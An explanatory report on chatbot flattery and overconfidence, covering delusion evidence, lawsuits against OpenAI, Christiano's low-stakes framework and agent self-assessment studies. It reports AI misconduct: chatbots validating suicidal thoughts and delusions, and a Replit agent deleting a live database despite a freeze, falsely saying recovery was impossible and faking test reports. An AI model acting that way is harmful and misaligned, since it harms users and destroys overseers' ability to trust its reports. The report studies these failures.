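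Much of the early evidence came from the press. A review cited by Au Yeung and colleagues found 17 possible cases in media reports, none validated by clinicians. Many of the people involved had existing mental health conditions. Someone entering a manic episode may sleep less, talk more and become fascinated by a grand idea, and a chatbot is available all night to discuss it. The illness would then explain the heavy chatbot use, but the logs would look much the same as if the chatbot had caused the episode.

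Delusions have also long featured new technology. Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 account of patients with schizophrenia who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them, in some cases through invisible wires connected to their beds. Nobody concludes from this that electrical machines caused schizophrenia. People who would once have had delusions about radio or television may now have them about ChatGPT.

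Psychiatric records offer some evidence that doesn't depend on journalists or volunteers. Olsen and colleagues, whose work Moore and colleagues summarise, searched a large collection of psychiatrists' notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Psychiatrists record chatbot use only if someone mentions it, so the true number is probably higher. But the notes reflect the impressions of patients or clinicians, and they can't show how the patients would have fared without the chatbot.

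Chatbots can also help people. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a chatbot called Therabot than people on a waiting list did. Therabot was a treatment programme, not a general assistant, so the trial is weak evidence that ordinary chats with ChatGPT help people. But it is evidence against the idea that talking to a machine about distress is harmful in itself.

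The sceptics are right that nobody has shown how many people became ill because of a chatbot, or whether anyone did who would otherwise have stayed well. The logs and the replayed conversations do show that chatbots often confirm false beliefs and elaborate on them. The best causal evidence that confirmation strengthens a belief comes from the experiments on quarrels, in which participants randomly assigned to receive flattery became surer that they were right, but being too sure about a quarrel is very different from psychosis.

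A direct experiment would be unethical because researchers would have to encourage delusions in vulnerable people. The most realistic alternative is to follow large numbers of users over time. Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers and public health authorities. Only OpenAI can use ChatGPT's data to examine whether users who received validating replies returned with stronger beliefs than similar users who received sceptical ones.

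Even if chatbots only worsen delusions that people already have, the harm can include a lost job, a broken marriage or a delay in getting treatment. A company would want to prevent that harm whether or not its product caused the original illness. A court deciding who should pay for a death would find the question of cause much harder to avoid.

### The lawsuits

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT, in which he had confided, validated his suicidal thoughts. Also in August, OpenAI announced changes that included referrals to crisis lines and human review of conversations that suggested a risk of physical harm. In a November court filing, the company denied responsibility, arguing that he had misused the product and that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to seek help.

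In November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging dependency, delusions and suicide. One concerned 23-year-old Zane Shamblin. According to RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026), his family found that ChatGPT had sent him approving messages when he told it he was about to end his life. The following month, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot companies demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs".

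By October 2026, private plaintiffs had filed dozens of such cases, some alleging that ChatGPT helped users plan mass shootings, according to Geo.tv's *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). The wrongful-death claims remain allegations, and Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) notes that they do not establish that OpenAI is liable.

Florida filed the first state suit against OpenAI in June, and on 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued. Each of the eight filed separately in its own courts, according to Report.az's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, though some reports describe a joint lawsuit. The eight states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable to earn users' trust, and that the chatbot reinforces delusions and encourages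 dangerous behaviour. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, blames a "trained tendency toward agreement" that overwhelms the chatbot's safety measures.

The states want civil penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT works. They also want a court to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure the models share human values. Mint reported that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, pointed to its protections for younger users and said the company would keep improving its safeguards. OpenAI also said it would work with states on "realistic" AI policies.

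The states may have an easier case to prove than the families. Their main claim is that OpenAI broke consumer protection laws by misleading people about ChatGPT's safety. This claim depends largely on what OpenAI told the public and what it knew at the time, so the states may be able to win it without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular person's death or delusion. They also accuse OpenAI of creating a public nuisance by endangering residents' health, and the disputed evidence about whether ChatGPT caused harm is likely to matter more for that claim.

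## Whether a general chatbot can be kept in low-stakes use

OpenAI responds to complaints about medical advice partly by telling users that ChatGPT is no substitute for professional care. If companies could hold people to such limits, flattery and overconfidence might do as little harm as the optimists expect. Whether companies can do this depends on what "low-stakes" means and on who decides how people use a chatbot.

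### Christiano's definition

Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. We care instead about the system's average behavior over a period much longer than its developers need to collect new data and retrain it. A program that recommends songs fits this definition. One bad song wastes a few minutes of a listener's time, and the developers can retrain the program before bad songs do much harm. A program that sets insulin doses doesn't fit, because a single wrong dose can kill.

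The definition also requires that AI systems can't quickly interfere with their own training or seize resources from people, because retraining would come too late if they could.

Under this definition, "low-stakes" describes the setting where a model is used, not how good the model is. In the discussion that followed Christiano's proposal, another researcher praised it for making an assumption about the environment rather than about the AI. Flattery itself is therefore neither low-stakes nor high-stakes, and a developer can't make a model low-stakes by training it.

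Christiano also gives the idea a mathematical form, which uses three quantities:

- ρ (rho) is the most that one decision can cost, compared with the best alternative.
- k is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions. The system makes about k more decisions before its developers can train it on the results of the current one.
- T is the total number of decisions.

The target is to keep the system's total shortfall, compared with one that always behaved as people wanted, within order ρk√T, where T is the number of decisions and "order" means that the formula leaves out a constant multiplier. Four times as many decisions only double this limit, so the limit on the average shortfall per decision halves. The system keeps making mistakes, but less often as it learns from them.

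In an invented example that drops the constants, a system makes a million decisions and its developers retrain it after a delay of 100.

| | A decision can cost at most 1 | A decision can cost at most 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Total shortfall (ρk√T) | 100,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| Average shortfall per decision | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| Decisions needed to bring the average down to 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 10^14 |

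The model is the same in both columns and learns at the same speed, so the whole difference comes from the setting. The last cell is a hundred trillion messages. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports about 2.6 billion messages a day to ChatGPT's consumer version in June 2025. At that rate, reaching a hundred trillion would take about 104 years.

ρ is a maximum, so the most dangerous question determines its value for the whole product. Suppose a chatbot answers 999 questions about films, each with a possible loss of 1, and one question about a drug, with a possible loss of 10,000. The drug question accounts for 10,000 of the total possible loss of 10,999, or about 91%. Someone who sampled the chatbot's conversations would almost certainly see only questions about films and might reasonably call the product low-stakes.

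The delay is also longer than it looks, because k counts decisions, not days. OpenAI took about five days to release the flattering update of April 2025, notice the problem and withdraw it, which was quick by the standards of most industries. At the June 2025 rate, five days amounts to about 13 billion messages, and training a better version takes longer than restoring an old one. Christiano notes that his target is meaningful only if ρk, the damage that the system could do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. A popular product can fail to meet that condition even when no single answer matters much.

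Nobody has proved that neural networks, the kind of program behind every chatbot, meet the target. The proofs cover simpler learning problems in which the error, plotted against the model's settings, forms a single bowl that training can descend without getting stuck. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks, arguing that where training falls short of the best possible model, it should hold back well-behaved and badly behaved models alike. He says the experiments he knows of fit this view, and that he would revise it if others didn't. The figures in the table show how the target changes with the stakes, not how any real chatbot would perform.

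### Why retraining may not remove flattery

The argument also assumes that developers can score each decision by its true value. Christiano deliberately set aside sudden, irreversible disasters so that he could concentrate on finding a good training objective, meaning the score that training tries to raise. Once the objective is right, low stakes are supposed to make retraining a sufficient remedy.

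Flattery is a defect in the objective. If users rate an agreeable wrong answer above a correction, a model that learns perfectly from every new rating will learn to agree more consistently. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one question in ten comes from someone with a mistaken belief, and that agreeing with the mistake causes that person a loss of 1. A model that has fully learned to please its raters agrees every time, so its average loss from these answers alone is 0.1 per question, whether it has answered a million questions or a hundred trillion. Under a good objective, with ρ = 1 and k = 100, the average loss in the earlier example would fall from 0.1 after a million decisions to 0.01 after a hundred million.

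Developers can reply that they are free to change the objective. In the discussion of Christiano's proposal, the same researcher said he liked the low-stakes assumption because developers only need an objective that rewards the right behaviour on the examples that actually come up in training, and they can correct it as they go. If approval ratings reward flattery, a company can get its scores from another source.

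One alternative is to have experts rate the answers, since a doctor is less likely than a patient to prefer a pleasing but wrong answer about a drug. OpenAI did this when it retrained ChatGPT with mental-health specialists in October 2025, and the results improved. But experts are expensive, each knows only one field, and the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI disagreed about a quarter of the time.

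A company could also score an answer by its results, for example by asking the user a week later whether the advice worked. This would correct for how pleasant the advice was to hear. But many outcomes never reach the company, and Christiano concedes that for some decisions nobody learns the right answer until years later. A man who wrongly believes he was right in a quarrel will still believe it a week later and report that the advice was good.

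Direct tests for sycophancy avoid both difficulties, because the testers know the right answer in advance. The tests take little enough effort to run on every new version, as OpenAI promised to do after the April update. But they cover only the behaviours that someone thought to test, and a model can pass some of them by pushing back on everyone, including people who are right.

Together, these remedies are good evidence that a company can reduce flattery while the stakes are low, provided it looks for flattery and gives up some of the approval that flattery earned. Ordinary retraining on ratings doesn't push a company to do either.

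Christiano doesn't regard low-stakes situations as safe. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change happens in tiny pieces over thousands of days. If people didn't understand what AI was doing there, it could still do enormous damage through small changes that no one could interpret individually. He was thinking of systems far more capable than a chatbot, but flattering advice about quarrels raises a similar worry. Chatterji and colleagues classify 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as about relationships and personal reflection, or roughly 50 million a day at the June 2025 rate. If some of the replies make people a little less willing to apologise, no single reply is a disaster, and no one complains.

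A later reviewer of Christiano's proposal was much more optimistic, writing that the low-stakes problem now looks quite easy and that existing techniques, though short of a formal proof, are enough to "declare victory" on it. Some of the medical experiments support this, since a little retraining stopped small models from justifying illogical drug requests, though not every company has trained its models to resist such requests. The reviewer's claim also covers only settings where a few bad answers don't matter, so even if it is right, it offers little reassurance about a chatbot that anyone can ask about a drug.

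### What people bring to ChatGPT

The developers of a song recommender decide what it will be used for when they design it, whereas users of a general chatbot decide this each time they type a question.

Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, studied about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. They took one message from each and had language models classify it, so no researcher read what anyone wrote. Over that period, the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73%. About 49% of messages asked for information or advice, 40% asked ChatGPT to produce something such as an email or a piece of code, and 11% did neither.

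Practical guidance, writing and seeking information made up about 77% of use. Computer programming accounted for 4.2% and role play for 0.4%. This use appears ordinary and mostly harmless, and the small share for personal relationships is evidence against the popular idea that people mainly use chatbots as companions.

But the categories are a poor guide to stakes. Advice on an exercise routine and advice on an illness can both fall under practical guidance, whose subheadings include "Health, Fitness, Beauty, or Self-Care". A letter disputing an eviction counts as writing. The sample also leaves out people under 18, users without an account, users who opted out of sharing their messages for training, and conversations that users deleted. People are probably more likely to delete a conversation about suicide than one about cooking, though the researchers could not check this.

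A program estimated how satisfied users were by looking for signs of pleasure or annoyance in their next message. Satisfied reactions outnumbered dissatisfied ones by more than seven to one for self-expression, which covers chitchat, personal reflection and role play, and by 2.7 to one for technical help. A likely reason is that users can test code by running it but have no similar way to check a comforting reply about a marriage. A company that followed these signals would conclude that its chatbot was doing best in the conversations where users had the most trouble finding mistakes.

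Newer OpenAI figures, reported in Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026), put practical guidance at 28.1% of messages in September 2026, still the largest subject category, and work at 32.2%. They suggest that the mix of subjects has changed only moderately. Comparisons with the 2025 paper are risky, however, because the two series differ even for months that both cover. For June 2025, seeking information accounts for 18.3% of messages in the newer series, against 24% in the paper for about the same time.

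Studies that measure health use specifically find more of it than these broad categories suggest. Health and medicine was the largest of 28 subjects in Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, which analyses 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that 65,689 American adults shared with researchers between July 2025 and June 2026. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) gives the company's count and a survey of American adults. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports a poll by KFF, a health policy research organisation.

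| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT messages worldwide about healthcare | more than 5% |
| OpenAI | Regular ChatGPT users who ask about healthcare in a given week | one in four |
| Rutgers University | American conversations mainly about health | 10.2% |
| Rutgers University | American conversations about health on a broader count, including emotional support | 22% |
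| KFF | American adults who used a chatbot for health information in the past year | 32% |
| OpenAI | American adults who say they used AI tools for health in the past three months | three in five |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile, since a shorter period should give a smaller figure. OpenAI asked about AI tools in general, a wider question, and has a commercial interest in the answer. The Rutgers panel members volunteered to share their chats, so they may not represent all users. Even the lowest figures describe very large numbers of people. One in four of the 800 million regular users OpenAI claimed at the time is 200 million people a week.

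Chatbots also get many legal and financial questions. In the Rutgers data, 7.8% of conversations involved politics, government or law, and 53% of those, or about 4% of all conversations, concerned the user's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation. Under the broader count of health conversations, a fifth were for emotional support, which is also about 4% of the total.

The Rutgers researchers looked for signs that people check a chatbot's answers. In political conversations, users asked for evidence 0.22% of the time and brought in an outside source 0.36% of the time. When they disputed an answer, 80% of the time they just asserted a view they already held. Users may check answers elsewhere without mentioning it, and they may take more care over their health than over politics. But the figures don't suggest that people routinely question a chatbot, and when they do object, they usually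 just assert their own view, which is the kind of objection a flattering model gives in to most easily.

Serious use of ChatGPT has increased as its audience has grown. Adam Fry, who leads its consumer product, told Kantrowitz in *ChatGPT Search Is About 20% of Google’s* that about two years earlier people had come mainly for help with writing and coding. Over the past year, he said, they had moved into many other subjects, and finance and health were a big part of that. Weekly users had just risen from 1 billion to 1.2 billion in two months. ChatGPT now searches the web before answering finance and health questions, which should reduce factual errors but doesn't stop a model from agreeing with whatever conclusion the user draws from the results.

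One commenter on Christiano's proposal wondered whether assuming fixed low stakes might accidentally favour training methods that raise the stakes. Training on approval could do this. In the experiments on quarrels, people who received flattering replies trusted the model more and were more willing to return with similar questions. People may therefore bring larger matters to a chatbot that has pleased them over small ones. Nobody has shown that this explains the move towards asking chatbots about health and finance. More accurate models, web search and the price of a doctor's appointment are also plausible causes.

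### What companies forbid and what they sell

A company could try to keep its chatbot in low-stakes use by making rules. In 2025 OpenAI's usage rules barred personalised legal, medical and similar professional advice unless a qualified practitioner took a suitable part in it. Some people took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering such questions, but the law firm Baker Donelson told its clients that the tools would work as before and that users could still ask for legal, medical and financial advice. The firm saw the change as essentially an attempt to limit OpenAI's liability.

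Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* reached a similar conclusion about the disclaimers of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Brenda Leong, a lawyer quoted in the article, said people bear some responsibility for understanding that the machine is "definitely not your lawyer, your doctor, or your financial adviser".

By June 2026 OpenAI had reworded the rule. It now forbids customers to build or offer AI tools that give other people tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Customers also may not imply that the AI holds professional credentials. The new rule is more sensible, because a business can hire a professional. But as worded it doesn't cover people who ask ChatGPT about their own symptoms, and they have no check at all on the answers they get.

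Meanwhile OpenAI has been building products for these questions. In January 2026 it announced a dedicated health section of ChatGPT, designed with input from physicians (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026). In July it opened the feature to American adults, who can connect their medical records and Apple Health data (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI can't easily claim that people misunderstand the product when they use it for medical questions, since it invites them to share their medical records.

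There are good arguments for the invitation. Many chatbot users in the British study of everyday illness left out important symptoms, and a chatbot that can read their records would have more information. Refusing to answer also wouldn't give a doctor to people who have trouble seeing one. OpenAI reports that seven in ten health conversations in the United States take place outside normal clinic hours, and that about 580,000 health messages a week come from places more than half an hour's drive from a general hospital. KFF found that trouble affording or reaching care was one reason people turned to chatbots, particularly younger adults.

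OpenAI describes the case of Ayrin Santoso, a tax professional in San Francisco whose mother in Indonesia suddenly lost vision. The family put it down to fatigue. ChatGPT warned of a possible hypertensive crisis and stroke, a blood pressure reading supported the warning, and the mother went to hospital and recovered most of her sight. OpenAI chose this story to promote its product, but it shows how a blanket refusal could harm people. ChatGPT also contradicted what the family believed, which a flattering model would be less likely to do.

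Users' opinions can't settle whether the benefits outweigh the errors. Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, reports for the Pew Research Center that people use chatbots for purposes ranging from making their own diagnoses to understanding lab results, and that nearly all of them find the information helpful. But people also like being flattered, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that the answers were right.

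A company could instead try to sort conversations and apply stricter rules to serious ones, as OpenAI does when it sends sensitive conversations to safer models. This works best when the subject is obvious. But a request for help with a polite email to an employer may look the same whether the sender is asking for a day off or giving up a legal claim. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model often lacks the context to judge harm, and here the company lacks it too. Since the company can't reliably tell which conversations are low-stakes, it is safer to train the model as though any of them could be serious.

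### When the model acts

Until recently, a chatbot's answer could cause harm only after a person read it and acted on it, which gave the user at least one chance to notice a mistake. An agent is a model that uses software tools to take actions such as editing files, sending messages or making payments. It may act many times before anyone reads its output.

If a bookkeeper wrongly believes that a supplier's invoice is unpaid and a flattering chatbot agrees, the bookkeeper may still check the bank statement before paying. A flattering agent with access to the account would pay the invoice a second time. If a chatbot wrongly states that code works, the programmer still has to run it, but an agent may release the code to customers and report that the job is done. In the tests on company accounts, models often shifted a figure towards the user's preference without disclosing it, and an agent could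 send such a figure to a client before anyone checked the filing.

Agents also build on their own earlier work. An agent with an independent 98% chance of getting each step right completes 20 steps without error only about 67% of the time (0.98^20). A false report can also hide an error from later steps. For example, an agent that wrongly records that its tests passed has no reason to go back and check.

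In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out Replit's coding agent, which writes and runs programs that users describe in ordinary language. Fortune (2025) reports, from Lemkin's social media posts, that he had put the project under a "code and action freeze" to prevent changes to the live system. The agent deleted the live database anyway, erasing records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

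When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that restoring an earlier version wouldn't work. That would have worked, and he recovered the data manually. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data permanently. According to NDTV, he also complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and misreporting its test results.

Much of this account comes from Lemkin, though Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live database and he called the deletion "unacceptable". The agent wrote that it had panicked, but this explanation deserves less weight because a language model can produce a plausible account of its behaviour without access to the cause.

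Flattery and overconfidence don't explain everything that went wrong. The agent broke an instruction when it deleted the database, which is nearly the opposite of going along with the user. An agent that always did as it was told would have respected the freeze, but it would also have deleted the database if Lemkin had asked for that by mistake. The false statement about recovery is a clear case of overconfidence, and the fake data is the same kind of fabrication that lawyers have found in their briefs. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged what the agent told him about the database, and that he would then have found out it was wrong.

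Almost all of Replit's changes were to the environment its agent works in. It began separating the database that developers experiment on from the one that customers use, improved its system for restoring earlier versions, and planned a mode in which the agent can discuss a project without changing it. Separating the databases protects the live data even if the model is as overconfident as before.

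### How agents judge their own work

A company might let agents act alone on easy jobs and send doubtful ones to a person. That works only if the agents can tell which is which. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested this on 100 programming tasks from a benchmark of real software projects. The tasks were hard, needing changes to about four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted them. A second copy of each model then inspected the finished work and estimated the probability that it was correct.

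| Model | Tasks it actually solved | Average estimate after inspecting the work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |

The estimates were too high and barely separated good work from bad. On the usual measure of this, a reviewer who guesses scores 0.5 and one who always rates good work above bad scores 1. The three models scored 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55, in the order of the table.

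Seeing the finished code may even have made the models' estimates worse. The researchers also asked for estimates before any work began, when a model could read only the task and the existing code. For all three models, these early estimates separated later successes from failures slightly better than the estimates made after seeing the finished code, though with so few tasks the differences could be chance. On a task about a web browser's dark mode, the model first estimated a 45% chance of success and correctly identified the main risk, that it might not know the exact setting the browser expected. It raised its estimate to 82% after reading a plausible solution, but that solution failed.

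The reviewer overrated fewer failed attempts when told to look for bugs instead of being asked whether the work was correct. The share of failed attempts given at least a 70% chance of being correct fell from 72% to 45%. The models solved 28% of the tasks on average, so about 72 of every 100 attempts would be faulty. If a company accepted everything rated 70% or higher, it would let through about 52 of those with ordinary review and about 32 with bug-hunting. Bug-hunting cost $0.52 a task, compared with $0.23 for ordinary review.

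GPT-5.2-Codex's improvement was mostly superficial. Its estimates fell by about the same amount on good and bad work, so it became less confident but no better at telling the two apart. The other two models lowered their estimates more on failed work, which is a real improvement if it holds up, but again the samples were too small to be sure.

The models also did not make up for one another's mistakes. In 87% of cases, all three agreed before starting on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. An organisation that treated agreement between three companies' models as three independent opinions would be badly misled.

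The reviewers in this experiment could read the code but not run it, because running the tests would have revealed the answer. In ordinary software development, a programmer would run the tests. The figures are most relevant to jobs where no such test exists, such as writing a contract, or where the agent itself reports whether the tests passed. Newer models may also judge themselves better. But the finding isn't confined to one benchmark. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) measured the stated confidence of agents running on GPT-5.1 across five sets of tasks. Confidence exceeded success on all five, with each of three ways of asking for it, and the typical gap ranged from 24 to 66 percentage points.

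### Keeping an agent's stakes low

In Christiano's terms, Replit's new safeguards reduce ρ, the most harm that one decision can do. A company can do the same with spending limits, backups, and human approval for irreversible actions. These measures can give an overconfident agent something close to a low-stakes setting. They are also easier to impose than any safeguard on private conversation, because one company can separate the databases of all its customers, but nobody can keep a man at home from taking his pills.

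Approval protects people only if it rests on something other than the agent's own report. A manager who reads that all tests have passed and clicks "approve" hasn't checked whether they did, and the gap between stated and actual success in these experiments suggests how often that report could be wrong. Approvals also slow the work down, which gives customers a reason to switch them off.

Customers also decide what to connect to a chatbot. A model that drafts emails can send them if someone gives it access to the account, and the developer may have tested only the drafting. Developers, too, have misjudged what their agents could access. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents under test had reached the systems of real organisations.
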